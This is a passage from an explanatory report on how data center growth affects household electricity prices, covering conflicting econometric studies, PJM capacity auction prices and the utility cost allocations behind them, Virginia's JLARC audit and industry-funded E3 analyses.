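The mistake probably comes from the formula Alvarez and colleagues use, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which they chose over the logarithm because it can handle zeros. The two behave alike for large numbers, but the inverse hyperbolic sine leaves small numbers, such as a price of $0.10, almost unchanged. If this explanation is right, the coefficient means an increase of 0.9 cents per kWh for each 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue. A home with average use would then pay about $97 more a year, compared with about $17 more if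 the increase were 0.9 percent.

When Alvarez and colleagues replace revenue with a yes-or-no measure of whether a county ever had a data center, the coefficient is 0.039. In dollars, this would mean that having a data center about doubled a county's price increase over 25 years, an effect so large that it is hard to believe.

Comparing only counties in the same state also lowers the coefficient from 0.009 to 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, so it could easily be zero. States differ in their fuels, taxes and regulators, and the original result may reflect those differences. But the coefficient could also have fallen because utilities usually charge the same rates across a whole territory. If data centers raised rates throughout a state, comparing its counties would not reveal the increase.

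Alvarez and colleagues have since revised the paper and replaced the instrument. The new one is based on where the terrain made long-distance fiber routes cheap to build and where a data center can connect to the fiber, multiplied by the growth of large facilities outside the United States. It does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern data center expansion, so it is less likely to just reflect older differences between them.

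Alvarez and colleagues still find that data centers raise electricity prices, but the increase now takes years to appear, whereas in the May version it was already present in 2005. The revised result should replace the May coefficients. It conflicts with the highway study on both direction and timing, because Watten and colleagues think savings build up over the years.

Garcia-Appendini, Mihet and Feher (2025), in *Is AI Trained on Public Money?*, detected no local effect on retail electricity prices in either direction. They matched data centers' electricity use from 2010 to 2023 with utility prices, and used differences in how attractive locations were to data centers as their instrument. A large, widespread effect would have been hard to miss, but the result doesn't prove that the effect was zero.

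### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Areas compared | Years | Customers | Effect on rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States in the same region | 2015–2024 | Households | Down about 2.4% per doubling of capacity |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties with a localized utility | 2010–2024 | All, and by class | Up about 5% overall, 3.6% for households |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties nationwide | 1995–2020 | All | Up about 0.9 cents per kWh, but nothing within states |
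| Alvarez and colleagues, revised | Counties nationwide | Before and after the modern expansion | All | Up, emerging later |
| Garcia-Appendini and colleagues | Local areas | 2010–2023 | Retail customers | None detected |

Watten and colleagues find a reduction in rates, while the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper finds an increase, but both results depend on comparing one state with another. When Watten and colleagues follow each state over time, they get −0.003, and when Alvarez and colleagues compare within states, they get 0.001. Both estimates are close to zero. An instrument is supposed to keep other differences between states from biasing the comparison. Both papers use instruments based on the location of fiber and get opposite answers, so at least one instrument must be picking up something other than the effect of data centers.

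The choice of years matters too. A study that starts in 1995 mostly covers small data centers that hosted websites and company records, and even those that opened between 2010 and 2023 averaged only 21 MW. Many utilities had spare capacity in the 2010s because demand was flat, falling 0.3 percent a year nationally from 2014 to 2020. Adding a 21 MW customer to a grid with spare capacity is about the most favorable case for rates, so it would be surprising if it had raised them much.

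Costs and savings may also arrive at different times. Using a theoretical model of an electricity market, Crampes and Estache (2026) find in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* that existing customers generally lose in the short run. Customers recover their losses later only if the data center pays for the capacity it needs and doesn't have too much bargaining power. Crampes and Estache also argue that the size of the losses depends on the details of each market, so results from one region or country often don't carry over to another. Studies that average over many US states with different rules could therefore find little effect even if rates rose in some states and fell in others.

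None of these comparisons can detect an increase that reaches every area equally. Suppose data centers in Northern Virginia raise the regional capacity price and add half a cent per kWh to every household's rate in PJM. Rates in Maryland, Pennsylvania and New Jersey would all rise by the same amount, so a comparison of those states would show no effect. Watten and colleagues tested whether data centers affect rates in neighboring states. They found a small increase that was not statistically significant, but the test provides little evidence either way because its F statistic was below 1.

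Comparisons between states also miss any effect on gas prices, which may rise across the whole country if power plants burn more gas to supply data centers. Watten and colleagues expect this effect to have been small, because generating power for data centers took only about 2 percent of US gas consumption in 2024, and exports tied US prices to a much larger world market. They note that this link broke in 2026, when the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz left US export terminals with no spare capacity. With more gas confined to the domestic market, extra demand from data centers would affect US gas prices more.

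A model of the power market can capture an increase that spreads across a region, because it doesn't need a comparison area. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, studies data centers' effect on wholesale prices using a model that finds the cheapest set of power plants to run in each hour. But wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, and the model leaves out the main reason rates might fall, which is that a large new customer helps pay for existing plants and wires.

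### After the studies' data end

The evidence that data centers did little harm before 2025 is a poor guide to their current effects. New sites are much larger, and they need transformers and turbines, which are now scarce. Garcia-Appendini and colleagues put their own null results into a regional model and found that demand increases larger than those up to 2023 could still raise household bills noticeably, unless regulation or outside power supplies offset them. Watten and colleagues also caution that supply constraints could reverse the reduction they found.

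Rivera Rivota and colleagues conclude from their review that growth in electricity demand is becoming a more important driver of prices. The national figures are consistent with this, since most of the inflation-adjusted increase since 2019 came in 2025. The timing doesn't show that data centers caused the increase, because higher gas prices and storm repairs also raised rates in some states that year.

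Data centers are most likely to have raised rates in PJM, because high capacity prices reached customers there in June 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, electricity bills grew most as a share of income in Washington, DC, Pennsylvania, Maryland and California, all of which except California are in PJM. The Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026) reports that the state's average residential "price to compare", the rate a utility charges for supplying power, was 15 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. The office attributes the recent increases largely to wholesale energy costs. Those costs include fuel as well as the effects of demand, so data centers could account for only part of the 15 percent.

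## How do regional power auctions pass data center demand on to households?

PJM's capacity price is what a power plant earns for keeping one megawatt available for one day to meet peak demand. It rose from $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024 to $329.17 for the year that began in June 2026. At the new price, a household responsible for 2 kilowatts of the region's peak demand pays about $18 a month more than at the old one.

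Data centers caused a large part of this increase, although there is no single correct percentage. Very little of the extra money has gone to new power plants.

### How the auction works

PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand for a delivery year, which runs from June to May. It adds a reserve margin large enough that it expects to run short of power only once in ten years. For 2028/29 it forecast a peak of 165,954 MW, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), and aimed for a margin of 20 percent.

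Power plant owners then offer capacity at a price, as do companies that arrange for customers to cut their use at peak times. PJM counts each plant at less than its full output, because plants break down and the wind doesn't always blow. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays them all the same price, normally the price of the most expensive one it needs. PJM charges utilities and other electricity suppliers according to their customers' share of peak demand. These companies pass the cost on to customers in the supply part of the bill.

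Because every plant gets the same price, a small increase in demand can be very expensive. Suppose a region needs 900 MW, and plants offer that much at $30 per MW-day, another 50 MW at $60, and a final 50 MW at $270. At $30, customers pay $27,000 a day. If the forecast then adds 100 MW of data centers, the grid operator has to accept every offer, and every plant gets $270 per MW-day. The data centers pay $27,000 a day for their own capacity. Everyone else pays $243,000 a day for the same 900 MW, nine times as much as before.

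Data centers affect the price before they open because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. It held its July 2026 auction about 23 months before the delivery year, and it normally holds auctions more than three years ahead. In the auction for 2027/28, forecast peak demand was 5,250 MW higher than the year before, and data centers accounted for 5,100 MW of the increase, according to the electricity supplier Calpine Energy Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). Households start paying the price set in that auction in June 2027, and will owe it even if some of those data centers open late or not at all.

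### Prices since 2024

The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows the monthly cost for a household responsible for 2 kilowatts of peak demand, assuming its supplier passes on the full auction price.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | PJM's estimate without the cap | Total auction value ($ billion) | Monthly cost for 2 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
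| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No temporary cap | 2.2 | $1.74 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No temporary cap | 14.7 | $16.20 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | 16.1 | $19.75 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | 16.4 | $20.01 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | 16.4 | $19.50 |

The 2024/25 price of $28.92 was the lowest in at least seven years, so measuring from that year makes the increase look especially large. The latest price is about twice the 2018/19 price of $164.77, before adjusting for inflation.

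In 2025/26, two areas paid more than the rest of the region because they couldn't import enough power. The price was $466.35 around Baltimore and $444.26 in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, according to PJM's *2026/2027 BRA Report*. Since then every area has paid the same capped price.

The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, Utility Dive reported. PJM later extended it to cover four auctions, including one scheduled for December 2026 with a cap of $337.83. A minimum price also protects investors if prices fall.

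The cap has saved customers a lot so far. PJM estimates that without it, the 2028/29 auction would have cost $13.3 billion more, for a total of $29.7 billion, and would have bought only about 77 MW more capacity. The price around Chicago would have been $776.69. These estimates assume that plant owners would have made the same offers without a cap, which PJM can't know. The cap could cost customers money later if it discourages companies from building plants.

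### How much of the increase data centers caused

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimates data centers' effect on total payments by rerunning each auction without their demand and comparing the results. Its estimate is $9.33 billion for 2025/26, according to S&P Global (2026), and $6.3 billion for 2028/29, according to Utility Dive.

| Delivery year | Monitor's estimate of payments due to data centers ($ billion) | Share of total payments |
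|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 9.3 | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 7.3 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 6.3 | 38% |
| All four | 29.4 | 46% |

Data centers accounted for 38 percent of the total, so payments were 62 percent higher than they would have been without them ($16.4 billion instead of $10.1 billion). The $29.4 billion includes what data centers pay for their own capacity, and the monitor's calculation removes all data centers from the forecast, including those that have run for years, so the figure should not be treated as a loss to households.

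The price cap explains most of the decline in data centers' share. It lowers actual payments but not those in the monitor's scenario without data centers, where the price is already below the cap, so the gap between the two shrinks. PJM estimates that the 2028/29 auction would have cost $29.7 billion without a cap. Data centers would then account for almost $20 billion, or about two-thirds.

E3 gives a lower figure for 2025/26. It attributes about half of the price increase from the previous year to growth in electricity demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, plant retirements and similar causes. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded E3's paper and reviewed it before publication.

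The market rules changed substantially. In the 2024/25 auction, PJM counted 100 MW of offered equipment as about 97 MW of capacity. In the 2025/26 auction, it counted the same amount as about 79 MW because it had adopted a stricter test of how plants perform when the grid is most strained. PJM also restated its capacity target using the new method, so supply tightened by less than these figures suggest.

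Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros put even more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), they estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They rebuilt the model, and their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to their version.

The monitor and E3 could both be right, because in a tight market the effects of separate causes can add up to more than the total price increase. In the earlier example, suppose that data centers add only 50 MW and a 50 MW plant that offered capacity at $30 retires. The price again rises from $30 to $270. If only one of these changes had happened, the price would have been $60, so either one can be held responsible for $210 of the $240 increase. An analyst who splits the increase in half and one who reruns the auction without the data centers will get different percentages from the same facts.

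The monitor's method is more useful for estimating how much data centers cost other customers, because it compares the price with and without them. E3's method is better for explaining why the price rose so suddenly in one year, even though data center demand had been growing for much longer.

### What reaches household bills

The increase from $1.74 to $19.75 a month comes to about 2 cents per kWh for a home with average use. This is compatible with the Berkeley Lab data, in which the average US household rate rose by only 0.9 cents after inflation between 2019 and 2025. In 2025, the higher capacity price applied only from June, so it added about 0.9 cents per kWh to PJM households' average cost for the year. Roughly a fifth of Americans live in the PJM region, so the national average would have risen by about 0.2 cents even if all of them had paid the full auction price.

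PJM notes that customers pay less than the auction total because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts. A utility that owns plants pays the auction price as a buyer but also receives it as a seller. Virginia households may therefore be better protected from high auction prices than those in New Jersey or Pennsylvania, where utilities buy most of their power, even though Virginia has far more data centers.

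For a household that pays the full 2026/27 price, data centers account for at most about $9 of the $19.75, based on the 45 percent share the monitor attributes to them for that year. The true amount is probably somewhat lower, since the monitor's total includes capacity for the data centers themselves.

Recent bills roughly match these amounts, although they include other costs. PECO, a utility with 1.7 million customers in southern Pennsylvania, raised its supply rate to 12.965 cents per kWh in December 2026. The monthly bill for a household using 700 kWh rose by $8.91, or 5.36 percent, according to *Pennsylvania's Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers* (Edwards, 2026). The rise in the capacity price from 2025/26 to 2026/27 would add about $3.56 a month for a household with 2 kilowatts of peak demand, so it probably explains less than half of the bill increase.

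PECO also cited plant retirements and the cost of electricity it bought in the fall. It told Edwards it could not attribute a specific part of the increase to data centers, so the evidence does not fully support the article's headline.

In Illinois, households paid 29 to 50 percent more for electricity supply in 2026 than in 2024, according to Sherman, who attributes the increase largely to record capacity prices. Capacity makes up about 20 percent of the supply charge there. If capacity cost less than a tenth as much in 2024 and nothing else changed, the supply charge would have risen by about 22 percent. That would account for most of a 29 percent increase but less than half of a 50 percent one.

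### What the higher price buys

A high capacity price is supposed to attract new power plants, which would eventually bring the price down. So far it has mostly moved money from customers to the owners of existing plants. Of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought for 2028/29, only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades to old ones, down from 774 MW in the previous auction. At $325 per MW-day, that new capacity will earn about $62 million, or 0.4 percent of the $16.4 billion total.

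The other money may not be entirely wasted, because a higher price can lead an owner to keep an old plant open or convert it from coal to gas. PJM (2025) described its July 2025 auction as an example of supply responding to price, and installed supply in the region grew by about 6,400 MW between the 2025/26 and 2028/29 auctions. But forecast peak demand rose by almost that much in a single year.

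Customers are also paying the maximum price without getting the reserves PJM wants. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of the target, leaving a reserve margin of 14.7 percent instead of 20 percent. According to PJM (2026), the grid will run with more risk, though this doesn't necessarily mean blackouts.

High prices have attracted little construction partly because companies can't build quickly. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the previous shortfall to supply chain problems and the surge in data center load. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) says that uncertainty about data center growth and future market rules also makes new plants unattractive to investors. A plant that lasts for decades needs more than a few years of high prices, and its owner can't count on prices staying high if governors and regulators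 are trying to lower them.

PJM now plans a separate one-time purchase of capacity. It postponed the purchase in September 2026 after FERC approved only part of the plan and raised concerns about how to divide the cost, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026). Under the revised plan, bidding opens in March 2027, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026).

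PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW instead of the 6,800 MW it first intended, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The revision makes it more likely that earlier auction prices reflected demand that won't arrive on time. Consumer groups and some FERC commissioners had already questioned the forecasts, according to R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, and PJM had begun asking large customers for some commitment before counting their demand.

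The next auction uses a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, 3.6 percent higher than the last auction's. With the same supply as in July, PJM would be about 9,500 MW short, so the price will probably reach the cap again unless PJM cuts the forecast substantially. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates have asked PJM to delay the auction until it removes data centers from the forecast. They say going ahead in December could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. The monitor also wants new data centers to bring their own power supply, so that errors in forecasting their demand would have little effect on other customers.

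### The price of electricity itself

Data centers also raise the wholesale price of electricity itself, which households pay for separately from capacity. As in the capacity auction, the most expensive plant needed sets the price paid to every plant, but this price changes every hour.

Kay and colleagues used a model of 3,368 coal, gas and oil units to compare wholesale power prices with and without data centers. They estimate that data centers raised prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide between 2021 and 2025. The effect was much larger in regions with many data centers, and at times when power was scarce.

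The range is wide because nobody publishes how much power most data centers use. About a third of the sites in the economists' dataset had no reported capacity, so they tried several assumptions. One has every data center running at full power all the time, which they consider highly unlikely, and their middle case assumes half that load. The model also keeps power flows between regions fixed and leaves out the cost of starting up plants, so it gives a benchmark but can't reproduce actual market prices.

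Kay and colleagues project that wholesale prices in 2028 could be about 20 percent higher with moderate data center growth and about 50 percent higher if developers build the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily. In their low and middle cases, the increase is between $5 and $20 per MWh. If suppliers passed on the full increase, a home with average use would pay about $4.50 to $18 more a month.

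These higher prices make it harder for data centers to lower household bills by sharing fixed costs. If data centers make up 5 percent of electricity sales and need no new equipment, they reduce the fixed part of everyone else's bill by 5 percent. If they also raise wholesale prices by 4 percent, the bill falls only if fixed costs make up more than 44 percent of it. If data centers reach 10 percent of sales and raise wholesale prices by 20 percent, that threshold rises to 67 percent. Kay and colleagues likewise conclude that fixed costs must be a very high share of the bill for customers to save.

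The calculation applies best to customers whose suppliers buy power at market prices, and less to those whose utility owns its plants.

### Other regions

The Midcontinent grid operator, MISO, also runs capacity auctions. In the part of Illinois served by the utility Ameren, the capacity price rose to roughly 14 times its level two years earlier, according to Sherman. The increase was similar in PJM, but fewer households in MISO pay the full increase because utilities in most of the region's states own power plants.

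Texas has no capacity auction, so a forecast of more data centers doesn't create a capacity charge for households, although it can still raise the price of long-term power contracts. Texas power plants earn money mostly by selling electricity, at prices that can rise very high during shortages. E3 notes that electricity demand in Texas has grown rapidly without unusually large increases in retail rates so far.

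That record doesn't show that the Texas system would protect households from a much larger increase in demand. Under developers' plans, Texas would pass Virginia by 2030 as the state with the most data center power demand. If power plants don't keep up with demand, Texas customers could pay through more frequent price spikes instead of a capacity charge.

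## How do utilities split costs between data centers and households?

A household's bill depends on the utility's total cost and on how the utility divides that cost among its customer classes. The utility's choice of formula can change a typical home's bill by hundreds of dollars a year. Cost shifting happens when one class pays costs that another class causes.

Most studies of data centers' bills find that data centers pay the share that utilities' formulas assign to them. But many formulas charge households for part of a power line that the utility built for one data center. A study that accepts such a formula will treat this split as fair.

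### From total cost to a household's rate

Consumer advocates, industrial customers and others can challenge the utility's figures in a rate case. The state commission then sets the revenue requirement, the total the utility may collect in a year.

A cost-of-service study divides the revenue requirement among the classes. E3 describes the usual steps:

1. The utility sorts its costs by function: generation, transmission, distribution, and customer services such as billing.
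2. It sorts them again by what drives each cost. Fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use, the cost of a power line depends mostly on peak demand, and the cost of meters depends on the number of customers.
3. It divides each cost among the classes according to their share of energy use, peak demand or customer numbers.
4. It designs rates that will collect each class's total. Households usually pay a fixed monthly charge and a price per kWh, and large customers also pay a demand charge based on their peak use.

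The third step leaves the most room for argument. *The Load Factor Effect* (Ahern, Alberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy use and peak demand of each customer class at Dominion in Virginia and puts Dominion's revenue requirement at $7.6 billion a year. The table divides that whole amount among the classes in three ways. A utility would use different methods for different costs, so the table only illustrates how much the choice of method matters.

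| Method | Households' share | Share of the class with most data centers | Household rate per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by energy use | 37% | 29% | 9.9 cents |
| Half by energy use, half by peak demand | 44% | 23% | 11.7 cents |
| All by each class's peak demand | 51% | 18% | 13.4 cents |

A home with average use would pay about $385 a year more under the last method than under the first. Methods that count peak demand assign more of the cost to households because household use is uneven. Households' average load is about 40 percent of their peak, compared with 89 percent for the class that includes most data centers.

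Both methods are reasonable. Utilities size their equipment for the peak, so peak demand causes much of the cost, but customers also use that equipment all year. Dominion uses the "average and excess" method, which adds a class's average load to the amount by which its peak exceeds that average. The two parts add up to the class's peak, so households' share, 50.7 percent, is almost the same as with peak demand alone.

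No objective standard settles disputes over how to split costs, according to *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative. Each group sponsors a study whose method favors it, and the utility has an advantage because it holds the records. Commissioners may also favor one side. Voters elect them in ten states and may reward low household rates, while a governor who appoints them may want low rates for big employers.

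### Power lines for one customer

When a utility connects a large data center to the transmission system, it adds the cost of the new lines and substation to its federally regulated transmission rates, which state commissions have to pass on to retail customers. By the time the cost reaches a state rate case, it has been combined with other transmission costs into a single total, with no record of which customer caused it.

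*Connection Costs*, a 2025 brief from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, lists 130 data center connection projects from 2024 in seven PJM states. They cost $4.36 billion in total, including almost $2 billion in Virginia and $1.3 billion in Ohio. The data center paid for its own connection in only six cases.

A Maryland utility planned to spend $35.4 million to connect a single 300 MW customer, according to *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts* (Jacobs, 2025). The projects for this connection then appeared in PJM's regional plan, through which their cost goes into the transmission rates of all the utility's customers.

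The $4.36 billion is a construction cost, which customers repay over decades. At 10 percent a year, it comes to about $436 million, or 5 percent of the $9.3 billion in capacity payments that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers for 2025/26. The yearly amount will grow as utilities build more connections, and Jacobs had already found another $2.5 billion in connection costs in early plans for the following year.

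The brief also doesn't subtract the transmission charges that data centers pay. At the same 10 percent, the Maryland connection would cost about $3.5 million a year. If the customer uses half its 300 MW, a charge of $2.70 per MWh would cover that. Households pay very roughly $22 per MWh for transmission, so a large customer could pay a much lower rate and still cover the cost of its own connection. The brief is good evidence that households share these costs, but it doesn't show that data centers pay less than the costs they cause.

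But households may not benefit from those payments. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, told regulators that revenue from data centers lowers rates only for its largest customer class, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. If so, households there help pay for the connections without getting any of the revenue.

Some utilities plan to recover the cost of upgrades from the data center later. Martin and Peskoe describe a contract that lets the utility AES add this cost to everyone's transmission rates, while a separate state tariff requires the data center to repay it. Ohio's consumer advocate objected that the wording was too ambiguous to protect other customers. FERC approved the contract in December 2024 and said the advocate could raise the issue in later proceedings.

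Utilities in different states share the cost of regional transmission lines. In December 2023, PJM, the regional grid operator, approved $5 billion of projects, citing power plant retirements and data center growth, mainly in Virginia. It assigned about half the cost to Virginia utilities and a tenth to Maryland utilities. Maryland's utilities charge households an average of 66 percent of transmission costs, so the state's households would pay about $330 million of the construction cost.

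PJM shares these costs on the grounds that regional lines make the whole grid more reliable and let cheaper power reach more customers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's households, challenged the method at FERC in May 2026, arguing that concentrated data center growth is the main reason for the projects. It estimates that Maryland homeowners will pay an extra $1.6 billion over the next decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026).

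Sharing costs across a region also spreads the risk that data centers never arrive. PJM divides half the cost of new regional lines according to each utility's share of demand. If a utility builds for data centers that don't come, its costs rise but its share of demand doesn't, so neighboring utilities pay part of the bill. Several of them raised this problem when AEP's Ohio utility proposed special terms for data centers.

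A data center can also avoid transmission charges by connecting directly to a power plant. Exelon, which owns utilities but no power plants, estimated that one such arrangement would shift $58 million to $140 million in network charges to other customers. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants and wants to supply data centers this way, disputed the figure. It says other customers only miss out on a saving they would get if the data center became a regular utility customer, and that this isn't a cost shift.

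### Confidential contracts

Utilities sometimes negotiate a special contract with a large customer instead of charging it a standard rate. If the price is lower than the cost of serving that customer, the utility will try to recover the difference from its other customers in a later rate case.

Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centers. Commissions frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis and routinely let utilities keep the terms secret. Few outside groups took part, so a commission often had only the utility's own calculation to show that other customers would not bear extra costs.

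These findings are evidence of weak oversight, but they can't show how much cost has shifted to households. Peskoe told Utility Dive that in many states the amount is impossible to calculate because so little information is public.

Duke Energy provides the paper's clearest example of a planned cost shift, though the case didn't involve a data center. Duke was competing with a more efficient power plant developer to supply small nonprofit utilities. It offered one large customer a $325 million discount, and its internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The plan became public only because the developer sued. The case shows that a utility can have a strong reason to shift costs and that regulators may not notice.

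In its review for the Data Center Coalition, E3 replies that regulators still check whether a customer's payments under a confidential contract cover the added cost. This doesn't answer the criticism that the checks are superficial.

The rules also vary a lot between states. Kansas lets its commission approve special rates for reasons such as jobs and tax revenue, and Mississippi has taken away its commission's power to review data center contracts. Kentucky allows discounts only when the utility has spare generating capacity, limits them to five years, and requires the price to exceed the added cost of serving the customer. Its commission recently rejected a contract with a cryptocurrency company under these rules.

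### Formulas that lag behind demand

A fair formula can still split costs incorrectly if the utility uses old data or a poor forecast. In a hypothetical example from JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a utility assigns 55 percent of its costs to households. Data centers then grow faster than forecast, and households' correct share falls to 52 percent. At a utility with Dominion's revenue, the three-point error would cost households $228 million a year, or about $85 for a home with average use.

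Virginia reviews Dominion's rates every one or two years, so it can correct such an error fairly quickly. The error would last longer in a state that waits longer between rate cases. It can also favor households if data centers grow more slowly than the utility expected.

Data centers can also reduce their share of grid costs by drawing less power during the hour when demand across the whole system peaks. Many large customers pay demand charges based on their use in that single hour. A data center that predicts the hour can run its backup generators then, so that its measured demand is much lower than the capacity the utility built for it.

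Suppose a power system has a peak demand of 10,000 MW, including 1,000 MW from data centers, and splits $1 billion of fixed costs among customers by their use during the peak hour. The data centers would pay $100 million. If they halved their use for that hour, they would pay about $53 million, and everyone else would pay about $47 million more.

This shift happens only because the utility built for the full 10,000 MW. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that if the utility could count on the data centers to use less power when needed, it could build less and everyone would save money.

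Virginia also lets most large data centers buy power from another supplier. If enough of them leave, the utility's remaining customers have to cover the fixed costs of its power plants.

### Fuel and purchased power

State commissions have to let utilities recover the wholesale power costs that FERC regulates. Utilities generally pass these costs on to customers without earning a profit, often through a charge for fuel and purchased power that applies to every kWh. If data centers raise wholesale prices, households pay more even when the utility has divided every cost correctly among its customers.

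The data centers also pay the higher price, but they don't compensate households for the increase. Martin and Peskoe argue that commissions could assign the extra cost to data centers but rarely do.

Whether higher wholesale prices count as cost shifting depends on the definition. E3 defines cost shifting as failing to recover the full cost of serving a new customer, including the customer's broader effects on the system. Higher wholesale prices seem to fit that definition. But E3 also says that rates can rise without cost shifting, as long as the utility allocates costs according to what causes them. Data centers can therefore raise household bills even when it is true that there is no cost shift.

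### Virginia's audit

JLARC hired E3 to check whether data centers were paying their share of costs at Dominion and two electric cooperatives. E3 calculated its own cost allocations and compared them with the utilities'. JLARC concluded that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them.

Dominion's cost allocations were close to E3's. Dominion assigned households 41 percent of generation costs and 55 percent of transmission costs, while E3 assigned them 40 and 53 percent. Dominion assigned 16 percent of transmission costs to the customer class that includes most data centers, and E3 assigned it 18 percent. The published percentages are rounded, but differences of this size would change the monthly bill of a household using 1,000 kWh by about $2 or $3.

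The audit could detect a utility dividing its existing costs unfairly. For local distribution equipment, it also found that contracts required data centers to pay for the substations built for them. But checking how total transmission costs are divided can't show whether a particular line was built for one customer. If Dominion builds a transmission line for a single data center and households pay 55 percent of it, the allocation still looks correct. JLARC and the Union of Concerned Scientists could therefore both be right.

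JLARC was much less reassuring about the future. It projected how much data center growth would add to the monthly bill of a Dominion household using 1,000 kWh, in 2024 dollars. One projection assumes Virginia complies with its clean energy law, which requires utilities to move to carbon-free power.

| Data center growth | Clean energy law | Added per month by 2030 | Added per month by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
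| All expected demand | Met | $23 | $37 |
| All expected demand | Not considered | $22 | $33 |
| Half of expected demand | Met | $7 | $14 |
| Half of expected demand | Not considered | $6 | $14 |

The same household paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023, so the increase by 2040 would be 16 to 41 percent. The lower end is more plausible because JLARC thinks it would be very difficult to build enough power plants and lines for all the expected demand. Even the lower case requires 80 to 90 percent more generating capacity by 2040.

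These projections assume that Dominion regularly updates its cost allocations, so data centers pay a growing share of the total. Households still pay more because they share the cost of new plants and lines, and because scarce supply raises market prices. JLARC suggested putting data centers in a separate customer class and assigning them more of the fixed costs, which Virginia could do through new tariffs, but this would not protect households from higher market prices.

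The Data Center Coalition cited JLARC's first finding in its reply to the Harvard paper, Utility Dive reported. In the statement Utility Dive quoted, the coalition did not mention the projected increase.

### Studies for the industry

*Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares what Amazon's data centers pay four utilities, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, with the added cost of serving them. Its authors work at E3, and Amazon funded the study, supplied data and reviewed the analysis. In every case, Amazon paid at least as much as it cost to serve.

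The estimated surplus for 2025 is $33,500 per MW, or about $3.4 million for a 100 MW site. PG&E, one of the four utilities, uses this figure in *How Data Centers Like Amazon's Can Lower Electricity Bills* (2026) to argue that data centers don't raise bills. But if a utility with Dominion's sales divided $3.4 million evenly over every kWh, a home with average use would save only about 50 cents a year.

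The study treats each site in isolation, so it can show whether one site covers the cost it adds under current conditions but not what happens when many arrive at once. Power Magazine notes that the study leaves out the regional transmission and new power plants that combined growth may require. Dozens of 100 MW sites can raise the price of power for everyone, even though a single one hardly changes it. This helps explain how E3 could find a surplus at individual sites and also project higher household bills for JLARC.

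The result also depends heavily on what new power costs. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), another E3 study, modeled a hypothetical 100 MW data center on Dominion's new rate for large customers. In the main case, the data center would pay $37 million more than it costs to serve over the life of the equipment. That surplus rises to $166 million with cheaper power sources and becomes a $92 million shortfall with more expensive ones. The developer CloudHQ funded the study.

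E3's 2026 review for the Data Center Coalition covers 11 studies and finds no evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past. Two of the main studies it relies on are E3's own, done for JLARC and Amazon. The review acknowledges that few quantitative studies exist and that many of them show correlation, not cause. With so little research, it can't rule out a subsidy under existing rates.

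In the most recent E3 study, which CloudHQ also funded, Ahern and colleagues tried to measure the effect of data centers on a whole utility. They estimated what Dominion's household rate would have been in 2023 without 1,589 MW of data center growth, and concluded that the growth lowered the monthly bill of a household using 1,000 kWh by about $2. In their main case, serving the data centers cost $704 million, while Dominion's formula assigned them $763 million of the utility's costs.

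The difference is only $59 million, so the saving would disappear if serving the data centers cost about 8 percent more. Ahern and colleagues tested 2,187 combinations of assumptions and found a saving in 98 percent of them, but they varied construction costs by only 10 percent in either direction. Their cost estimates for gas and solar plants also date from 2018, before the recent jump in the cost of building gas plants.

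Fuel may be a bigger problem, because the study's list of costs that Dominion would have avoided includes power plants, pipelines and transmission, but not fuel or purchased power. The $7.6 billion total appears to include both, since it produces Dominion's full household rate of 13.4 cents. The data centers would have used about 12.5 million MWh, which would cost $375 million at $30 per MWh. If the calculation leaves out this expense, including it would turn the estimated saving into a cost.

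## Do special rates for data centers protect households?

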